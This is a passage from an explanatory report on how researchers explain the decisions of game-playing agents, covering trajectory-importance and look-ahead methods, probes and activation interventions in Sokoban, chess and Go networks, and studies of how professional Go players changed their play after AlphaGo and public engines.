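The model first uses a neural network to summarise each step and the episode as a whole. It then uses a statistical method called a Gaussian process to capture how steps relate to each other within and between episodes. To predict the reward, it multiplies the resulting number for each step by a weight and adds up the products. A large weight marks a step as important. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so to explain a particular game the method also looks for steps that are strongly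 correlated with the important ones.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and report that it identified important steps more faithfully than the alternatives. They also used these steps to attack agents and to correct agents' mistakes. They report that in a user study, the method helped people identify good policies and investigate failures. A developer who knows where an agent tends to lose can start looking for the fault there.

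But a step can matter to the result without the agent having any particular reason for taking it. "Faithful" here means that the explanation reflects what determined the reward, rather than what determined the action. The method also uses only behaviour, so it couldn't tell the two corridor agents apart if they produced the same episodes.

### Comparing the path with alternatives

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) address the contrastive question of why the agent took one path and not another. They rank recorded trajectories by importance, then test what happens when the agent departs from the best one.

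A common measure of a state's importance is the difference between the values of its best and worst actions. The team multiplies this by a second factor, which in the version that worked best measures how close the agent is to its goal:

importance = (highest action value − lowest action value) × |V(s) / V(final state)|

V(s) is the state's value. On square 4 of the corridor, the first factor is 7 − 5 = 2. If we take square 6, with a value of 9, as the final state before the coin, the importance of square 4 is 2 × 7/9, or about 1.56. The importance of square 6 is 2. A trajectory's importance is the average over its steps, so a trajectory that spends many steps far from the goal gets a lower score.

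The team tested the ranking on trajectories collected throughout training, which included good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the five highest-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and an average length of 319 steps. The usual measure, which lacks the second factor, selected trajectories with an average reward of 117 that all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was small: 68.8 steps compared with 70.0. The team tried several versions of the second factor and preferred this one because of its results, so tests in other environments would be a fairer comparison.

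In the second stage, the program takes the highest-ranked trajectories and picks the one with the best outcome. At each state along that trajectory, it makes the agent take a different action and then follow its usual policy. In Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the original, and in LunarLander, every alternative had a lower reward. When the team started from the trajectory that the usual measure had selected, some alternatives were better than the original. This is evidence that the new ranking finds good trajectories, although choosing the one with the best outcome also makes the alternatives more likely to be worse.

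Comparing the path with alternatives justifies it by showing that it was better, but doesn't show why the agent took it. If we make either corridor agent step left on square 4, it then walks right to the coin and gets a return of 5 instead of 7. The comparison favours the original path equally for the agent that seeks the coin and the one that ignores it.

The importance scores have a similar weakness. The team trained its agents with PPO, in which a value estimate guides learning but a separate policy output chooses the actions. The ranking relies on the value estimate, and the CoinRun experiments showed that this estimate need not match the agent's apparent goal.

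Clifford F and colleagues also found that their method is less useful once an agent is fully trained, because most of the agent's trajectories are then almost equally good and ranking them reveals little. They suggest finding the few critical states within a single trajectory and testing alternatives only there. This would shorten the explanation, but it would still compare outcomes. They report no user study.

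### Looking ahead with a simulator

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) compares an agent's possible futures before it acts. Its method, SPOT, samples actions from the agent's policy and simulates where each one leads. It repeats this from each new state to build a tree. The path with the most samples at every level is the agent's most likely future. For contrast, SPOT also traces a path that starts with the second most common first action and follows the most common actions from there.

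The method's mathematical guarantee is modest. As the number of samples grows, the most frequently sampled action will almost certainly be the one with the highest probability under the policy, provided there is a single such action. For an agent with a policy network, one could read that action directly from the network's output. The guarantee doesn't establish that the agent itself considered the futures in the tree.

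Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on an agent that controls the traffic lights at one simulated junction. The agent chooses a signal every five seconds, and the tree extended three choices ahead, with 100 samples at each point. SPOT compares the two paths on measures such as expected reward and queue length, and advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

The researchers then blocked a lane beyond the reach of the traffic sensors. The agent's input still looked normal, and an explanation based on Shapley values gave no sign of trouble because it used only that input. Ten seconds after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and choose a different signal. Another 250 seconds later, with the lane still blocked, it advised trusting the agent.

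The first recommendation shows what looking ahead can add, but it is weak evidence that SPOT detected the effects of the blockage. Few cars could have queued in ten seconds, and the case study includes no matching run with a clear road, where SPOT might have given the same advice. The method also relies on a simulator, which in a real city would have to include a blockage that the sensors had missed. Gozlan and Goldman do not report how often the advice was right overall, and they have not yet run the user study they plan.

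SPOT's tree resembles AlphaGo's search, but the traffic agent chose its signal without a tree, while AlphaGo used one to choose its move. When SPOT advised the operator to intervene, the tree favoured a different signal from the one the agent strongly preferred, so the agent couldn't have based its choice on the comparison in the tree. To find out whether the agent had looked ahead at all, researchers would have to examine the activity inside its network.

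## Evidence of plans inside trained networks

An agent that plays without a search procedure might still look ahead if training has built something like a search into its network's layers. To establish that it has a plan, researchers need to show that the network represents what the agent will do later and that this representation affects what it does now. They look for the representation with probes and test its effect with activation interventions.

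### Probes and activation interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as where the agent will be three steps later. The usual kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations.

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The grid robot with a table of moves always takes the same route from a given square, so a probe given the square could learn to predict the whole route, even though the robot doesn't represent one. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

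A network may not use all the information it contains. The corridor agent that always steps right receives the coin's position in its input, and its layers may pass that position along. A probe could then read the position perfectly, even though it affects none of the agent's steps.

An activation intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers keep the input fixed, change some activations while the network runs, and check whether the action changes. They can set activations to zero, add a pattern to them, or copy in values from a run on a different input. If they overwrote the coin's position inside the two corridor agents, the coin-seeking agent would turn round and the other would keep walking right. A large enough disturbance will change almost any network's output, so these experiments also need a comparison, usually with random changes of the same size.

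### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no component for predicting how the board will change. (AlphaGo's search works out the position after each move from the rules of Go.) The agent's network has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the agent could store a plan there, but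 the design doesn't require it to.

Earlier research found that agents of this type solve more levels if they have to wait before moving. This suggests planning, though learned rules of thumb might produce the same benefit. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

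#### Reading the plan

The team guessed that the network would store its plan as two labels for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". For example, if the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right, the push label is "right" for both the box's current square and the square to its right.

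These labels depend on everything the agent does later, so nobody can fill them in until the episode ends. Yet probes with only 160 weights predicted them from the 32 numbers stored for a single square, far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the team decoded the whole board at once, the predicted labels usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing.

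Decoding the labels after every tick showed that the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one level, the labels first traced a direct route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. In another, a box's path moved to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The evidence for this condition is weaker than for their other two, because it consists of individual examples that they interpreted by eye.

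They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes became more accurate as the ticks passed. Accuracy here means agreement with what the agent later did, so the increase shows that the plan was settling, but not necessarily improving. But the ability to solve more levels after waiting appeared at about the same stage of training as clear labels in the network, which suggests the two are connected.

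#### Changing the plan

To alter the plan, the team took the 32 weights that a probe uses to recognise "never" and added them to the network's 32 activations for a square. This pushes the network towards representing that square as one the agent won't use.

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The team then added the "never" pattern along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

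| Layer altered | Agent walked the long route | Same test, random patterns | Agent pushed the box along the long route | Same test, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between patterns. Some of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the short route. This can't explain the whole result, because the probes' patterns did much better in every comparison. The team had also marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to produce the rest. In the examples they decoded, it had formed a new path along that route.

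At least one agent without search therefore does represent its trajectory, and it takes a different route when researchers change the representation.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a separately trained network of the same type. Its three layers have 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The team inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represent future movement, which they call path channels. In one of them, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

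The network updates the channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies around every square. In a simplified example of how kernels build a path, a row has squares numbered 1 to 7, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6.

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the "push right" channel on square 2, where the box is, and on square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target.
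2. Other kernels, which the team calls plan extension kernels, spread the activation from square 2 forwards to square 3 and from square 5 backwards to square 4.
3. The channel is now active on squares 2 to 5, which is a complete path.
4. Negative values at the target and at the box keep the path from running past either end.

If square 4 is a wall, it gets a negative value instead. The same kernels spread this value back along the path to the box, which weakens "push right" there and lets a different direction replace it. The network can therefore abandon a blocked route without a separate procedure for backtracking. Other kernels extend paths around corners, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

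When the channels for two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. The team tested this in a level with two equally good routes. Normally the network settled on one route within a couple of steps, but when the team removed the connections between the two channels, both stayed active. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, such as when a second box must cross the same square in another direction after the first.

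To test whether the path channels matter, the team erased what those channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to work from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

#### Are probes only predictive?

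Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change single actions in 10,000 game situations. For box movements, altering the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using patterns from probes worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, altering the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probe patterns worked 20.7% of the time. The team concludes that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

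This overstates the contrast. For boxes, the two methods were almost equally effective, and Bush and colleagues used probes to redirect the agent's walk in at least 90% of levels. Even a probe that mixes causal channels with irrelevant ones can evidently steer an agent, but it doesn't show which channels are causal. Studying the channels directly is better for that.

#### Why the agent takes the shorter route

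The network favors short routes because its kernels extend every path at a similar speed, so a short path usually connects the target to the box first and then suppresses the other paths. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They found no sign in the path channels that the network gives long routes a lower value, although the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

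The faithful explanation of why the agent took one route rather than another is that this route connected first, which no observer would have guessed from watching it play. The network doesn't compare lengths. "It took that route because it was shorter" is still true as a justification, and the step penalty probably explains why training produced such a network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

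The algorithm in the Sokoban network is fairly easy to see because the plan has the same layout as the board. Algorithms in chess networks are harder to see because pieces move in different ways and an opponent replies. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero to play several games. Like AlphaGo Zero, it normally combines a network with tree search.

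*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

The team started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the ones a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones Leela didn't solve, which left about 22,500. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6 (move 1), Black captures it with a pawn (move 2), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (move 3). If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

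#### Copying activations from another position

The researchers test this with activation patching. They make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly alters Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's. They run Leela on both positions, then run it on the original again, replacing its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela becomes less likely to choose the winning move, the replaced activations contained something needed for that choice.

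The team measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where move 3 ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares not involved in move 1, move 3 or the altered piece, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

They then looked for the path by which information about move 3 reaches move 1. The network, a transformer, passes information between squares through components called attention heads. In one of these heads, a single number controls how much passes from the square of move 3 to the square of move 1. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, but setting this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

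Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the team blocked the relevant heads from moving information out of the destination square of move 3, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. These heads may help compute what the piece could do from that square. A probe predicted the destination square of move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

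Together, these results are strong evidence that a future move influences the present one. But they come from difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also point out that they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

#### Longer lines and alternatives

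Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to moves 5 and 7, counting both sides' moves, so move 7 is the player's fourth. Probes still predicted move 7's destination square better than chance, but with low accuracy, and Cruz suggests that this is close to the network's limit.

To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network gave about equal probability. Disrupting the square of move 3 in one line often made the network favour the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network compares the lines by what happens later in each.

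The mechanism is not equally important in every puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and when the line ends in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves all end on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect, so it is unclear whether the network uses that information. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

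The disagreement is partly about words. A network that has learned a pattern such as "sacrifice here, recapture, mate there" represents future moves and acts on them, so it has a plan as defined here. But if it has learned only such patterns, its look-ahead could fail in positions that don't fit any of them, whereas a general search would still work.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

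Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether look-ahead determines the move Leela's network chooses. They passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. This technique, the logit lens, shows roughly what the network would play if it stopped at a given layer.

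In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, the network could have forced checkmate in two moves, but its final output gave the right first move a probability of only 5.8%.

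Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the middle layers had found the right move by luck. They found that look-ahead still worked and raised the right move's probability, though not enough for the network to choose it. Patching the square of move 3 again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the checkmate example, setting the single attention number to zero reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

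#### A preference for safe moves

In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The team suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and called such preferences "safety priors". Here "prior" means a general tendency acquired in training, not a move's probability before search.

To measure the tendency, they took ready-made scores for features such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine. For each layer, they calculated

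Δc = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the score. If a quiet move with a probability of 0.8 improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice with a probability of 0.2 reduces it by 30, the result is 16 − 6 = 10, a mild preference for safety. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

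The team then calculated which change to the activations would weaken these preferences and applied it. The best version reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is less clear that the intervention worked only by stopping the network from overriding an answer it had already found. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Most of these puzzles reward aggression, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves might produce some correct answers whether or not look-ahead had already found them. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they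 can't describe exactly how the network implements the preference.

They did rule out another explanation, that training had taught the network the wrong answer. Leela's network learns to match the visit counts of a tree search. The team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move. Training would therefore have rewarded the right answer if these positions had come up. Caution probably works well in most games, and the network also applies it to rare positions where caution is a mistake.

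#### What this means for explanations

Leela's network represented the winning line in its activations but played a quiet move because it gave more weight to something else. Neither the activations nor the move would be enough to show this alone, since someone who found the checkmate in the activations might reasonably expect the network to play it, and someone who saw only the move might think the network had missed it.

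These cases are easy to notice because the move doesn't match the plan. Even when they match, the plan may not be the reason for the move. The team looked at forgotten puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first. Cutting the key attention connection removed the winning move from first place in only 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, either the look-ahead reached the decision by another path or simpler rules were enough to keep the move first. Researchers therefore have to test the plan's effect in the same position whose move they want to explain.

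Inside a network, later layers can override any result from earlier layers. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where late layers replace a correct intermediate answer with a false one suggested by the examples in the prompt. AlphaGo's search record doesn't have this problem at its last stage, because a fixed rule turns the visit counts into a move.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

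The closest study for Go is Du's (2023) *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which examines Leela Zero, the public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, without its search. Du chose ladders because they seem to require looking ahead. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move and the defender can only extend, so the two sides zigzag across the board until the defender runs out of space at the edge. But the defender can escape by connecting to another of their stones in the ladder's path. That stone, called a ladder breaker, may be many moves away when the ladder begins.

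Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a breaker, a distant stone that makes the ladder fail. The network's typical probability for the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it, so its output clearly depended on that stone.

To locate the breaker's effect in the network, Du copied activations from the positions with a breaker into the positions without one. Copying channel 118, one of the network's 256 channels, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect of adding a breaker, measured in log probability. An effect of that size would lower the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, even though the board still has no breaker. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the effect.

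The judgement also forms very early. Each of the network's 40 layers can carry information at most two points in any direction, and channel 118 responds to the breaker almost as soon as information about it could arrive. This leaves few layers in which the network could follow the chase move by move.

Channel 118 seems to indicate that a defending stone lies in a certain direction, but it doesn't detect the ladder itself. When Du removed the ladder by moving one of the attacker's stones, the network stopped recommending the move, but the channel's activity was nearly identical. Other parts of the network must therefore recognise that there is a ladder for the stone to break. Du couldn't fully explain how the channel gets its values. The 154 most important contributions from earlier layers accounted for only about 40% of its effect. Ladders that run in other directions appear to have similar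 channels.

The study therefore explains what causes the network's judgement about the future, but doesn't show that the network represents the future moves. A rule such as "don't start a ladder if there is an enemy stone on the diagonal" would give the right answer in these simple positions without any planning. In a comment below the post, an experienced Go player describes positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is about to be captured, and suggests that such networks learn heuristics that nearly always work instead of a correct general method. Du's results fit this view, though they don't prove it. The network was also less accurate on ladders that began with more or fewer stones than usual.

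### How complete these accounts are

Of these agents, researchers have a causal account of a whole trajectory only for the Sokoban ones. They can read the intended route, describe how the network builds it, and change it to make the agent go another way. The account is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels and described the algorithm's main parts but not every calculation.

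The evidence has held up outside the original network, however. The same team found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights. They also used their understanding to predict how to improve the agent, which had trained on ten-by-ten boards. Longer paths tended to fade before they were complete, and strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a level on a 40-by-40 board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

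Leela Chess Zero's network is much larger, with 109 million parameters, and is understood in much less detail. Interventions have shown that a few future moves affect the present one in selected puzzles, but nobody in this line of research has described the algorithm. The tests of the safety preference used a single network. In Leela Zero, which has 47 million parameters, Du traced most of one tactical judgement to one channel. Explaining a move like AlphaGo's move 37 in the same way would require finding what the network represents about the whole board many moves later, and the ladder study gives no evidence that it represents later moves at all.

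## What Go players learned from AlphaGo and its successors

Go players have had to learn from only the moves, win rates and expected continuations that AlphaGo and its successors produce, without seeing how the programs compute them. Within a few years, players had changed how they open the game. Researchers and players still disagree about whether the change reflects understanding or mostly memorization.

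### What players could study

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players could study only what the company published, including AlphaGo's games against people and itself, Fan Hui's commentaries, and an online tool for teaching openings. According to a post in the forum thread *Guess the black stones*, the tool contains AlphaGo Master's evaluations of openings from strong amateurs' games up to 2017. In the post's example, AlphaGo Master rated 6 of the first 15 moves as suboptimal, and moves 16 to 35 were its own first choices. The tool was a fixed collection, so players couldn't use it to analyse positions from their own games.

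They could do that with public engines. In February 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated Leela, his older Go program, with AlphaGo's deep-learning methods. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) counts the updated Leela as the first public program at least as strong as the best human players. Leela Zero followed a few months later. Facebook AI (2019) reports that a prototype of its ELF OpenGo engine won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

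A player with an engine at home can set up any position, try a move and see how the engine's estimates change. In an interview in *go lives* (Lantz, 2026), the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that KataGo's score estimates made it more useful for study than earlier engines, because people judge a game by counting points.

### How the opening changed

Many games begin with a stone on a star point, four lines from each of the two nearest edges. The opponent can invade that corner by playing on the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. The invader takes the corner territory, but the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals used to consider this a bad trade for the invader early in the game and usually waited. AlphaGo and the engines often invaded within the first few moves, and professionals began to do the same.

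One continuation of this invasion is a joseki of more than 50 moves that can settle a quarter of the board. Professionals call it the "AlphaGo joseki", according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. It is also known as the flying knife.

Players also became more willing to leave a corner pattern (joseki) unfinished. Morse says players learned that they can break off any pattern when a move elsewhere is worth more, and that this lesson was more important than the engines' new patterns, which people had first expected to copy. By mixing unfinished patterns in several corners, a player can lead an opponent who knows each pattern separately into a poor overall position. Morse thinks general principles now matter more than memorised sequences, except in a few long joseki such as the flying knife.

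Game records suggest that players also came to rely on far fewer corner patterns. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used professional games from 2003 to 2021 to compare standard patterns before and after Leela's update. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board.

| Measure | Before February 2017 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
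| Share of the pattern that later became the most common | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns in a year | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The last measure, the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same, rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Choi and colleagues also found that the new patterns gave the two sides more equal chances, as measured by an engine's win rates. Players spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game.

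The change was larger among the strongest players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues link the gap to engines not explaining their moves. In their view, a very strong player can work out why a suggested move is good and how to continue after it, while a weaker professional gets less from the same suggestion.

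This account is plausible, but the data show only which patterns players chose, not what they understood. The top players may simply have spent more time with engines or copied them more closely. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how each player studied.

### Are professionals playing better?

The largest study of the quality of professional play is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. Each move received a score:

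quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's preferred move − win rate of the player's move)

If KataGo's preferred move has a win rate of 54% and the player's move has 51%, the score is 97. A player who chooses the same move as KataGo gets 100.

The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. In the team's statistical model, which accounts for differences between players, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Small improvements per move add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

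The 2021 study by Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement using Leela Zero to evaluate moves. It covered the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, or 750,990 moves. Before Leela's update, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement was largest early in the game. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistakes were less severe.

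Choi and colleagues also found that Japanese players improved less than Chinese and South Korean players, whose countries had shown more interest in AlphaGo. The difference was 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The gap between countries makes it less likely that something unrelated to AI improved everyone's play at the same time. Players under 28 also improved more than older ones.

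#### AlphaGo or the public engines?

In *8 years later*, Lee Sedol (2024) writes that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. They couldn't have used the program directly, so he may mean its published games or the engines modelled on it.

The timing of players' improvement can't separate the effect of the engines from that of AlphaGo's games. In the 2021 study, the quality of opening moves stayed flat for almost a year after AlphaGo beat Lee, then rose as soon as Leela's update came out, which seems to favour the engines. But AlphaGo Master won its 60 online games against top professionals only a month before that update, so players could have learned from those games as well as from Leela.

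Some researchers think that Leela Zero helped players more than AlphaGo had because it showed the continuations it expected as well as its moves. The writer Henrik Karlsson doubts this. His impression from online discussions among players who use Lizzie, a program for viewing an engine's analysis, is that they rarely study the continuations and mostly look for the moves where their win rate suddenly dropped. If that is typical, the engines have helped by showing players which moves were mistakes, and players have had to find the reasons themselves.

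#### Did new moves cause the improvement?

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all previous ones. If the first nine moves had appeared in an earlier game but the tenth made the sequence new, the game had a novelty score of 60 − 10 = 50. After 2016, these departures came earlier.

Novel moves also got better. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09. But they seem to have contributed little to the overall improvement. Each game has one novel move, which improved by about 1.1 points, while the other 59 moves improved by about 0.6 points each. On these figures, novel moves account for roughly 3% of the total gain. They might still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

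### Memory or understanding?

Professionals could have improved their scores just by memorising what an engine plays. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

| What they examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total | Quality still rose |
| Moves made after move 20, when 99% of games are already unlike any earlier one | Quality rose up to move 50 |
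| Replies made just after the opponent departed from KataGo's first choices | Quality rose |
| Only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's first choice | They still came earlier in the game |
| The novelty scores after adding 600,000 moves from AI games to the earlier record | Almost no change |

They conclude that memorisation can't fully explain the improvement. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, thinks these tests misunderstand what Go players memorise, as explained in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* Chess players learn whole positions, but Go players learn patterns for one corner or side, and these areas hardly affect each other early in the game. One of the blogger's practice games differed from every game in a database of 80,000 from move 7 onwards. At move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised as part of local patterns.

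The blogger adds that the early game often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value. Strong players know many of these, so they can depart from KataGo's first choice and still be playing from memory. They may also have memorised replies for when an opponent departs from it.

This reply also helps explain how novelty could increase while the variety of corner patterns fell. If players used only ten patterns in each corner, they could still combine them in 10,000 ways across the four corners, and they could create more sequences by changing the order of moves or breaking off a pattern early. A whole-board sequence can therefore be new even when every corner pattern in it is familiar. The 600,000 added moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, so they would miss most of these sequences.

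Shin and colleagues' tests are good evidence against memorised whole-board sequences, but they don't rule out memorised local patterns. Still, a player needs some judgement to choose a pattern that suits the rest of the board. The higher scores could come from choosing better patterns, playing better moves within them, or both.

#### What happens after move 60?

Professional games last around 240 moves when neither player resigns, and the blogger believes most of the important decisions come after move 60. An earlier study by members of Shin's team found no improvement after move 60, so the later study covered only the moves up to that point. The blogger concludes that players have copied the engines' openings without understanding them well enough to play better once the game becomes complicated.

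The blogger also points out a weakness in the quality score that makes this conclusion less certain. On an empty board, the blogger's engine gave White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5, so one point of komi changed White's chance by 16 percentage points. But a player who is far ahead can lose several points and still be almost certain to win. If many games are nearly decided by the later stages, players could have become better at keeping points in those stages without much effect on their quality scores.

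Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, says that AI has enormously improved both the opening and the endgame, but that games are still decided in the middle (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*). This is one well-informed player's opinion, and it conflicts with the view that all the gains come in the first 60 moves.

#### An engine as the judge

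All these measurements rely on an engine to rate moves. Professionals who train with KataGo will tend to adopt the moves it rates highly, including any it overrates, and KataGo will then rate their play more highly. Leela Zero is only a partly independent check, because it learned by similar methods. Results of games between professionals can't show a general improvement either, because each win is another player's loss.

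Researchers could learn more from the existing games by measuring mistakes in points instead of win rates and extending the analysis to the end of the game. They could also look for moves where the local pattern was new. If the quality of those moves also rose, and engines trained by different methods gave the same result, local memorisation would be a much weaker explanation.

An experiment would be more direct. Players could study an engine's moves in one set of positions, then face unfamiliar positions where the same idea applied in a different form and memorised moves wouldn't help. Researchers have tried something similar with chess grandmasters, using ideas taken from a chess program.

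### How players look for reasons

Professionals now practise daily with engines such as KataGo and reproduce the suggested moves instead of developing their own style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, which summarises a February 2026 MIT Technology Review report. Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time.

That percentage is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because strong players evidently agree with engines quite often without having learned from them. In the study by Shin and colleagues, about 40% of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those games took place before strong engines existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so they aren't directly comparable.

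The forum user towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes Lee Sedol from the same report. Lee said that he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. According to the report, even top players don't understand all of AI's moves.

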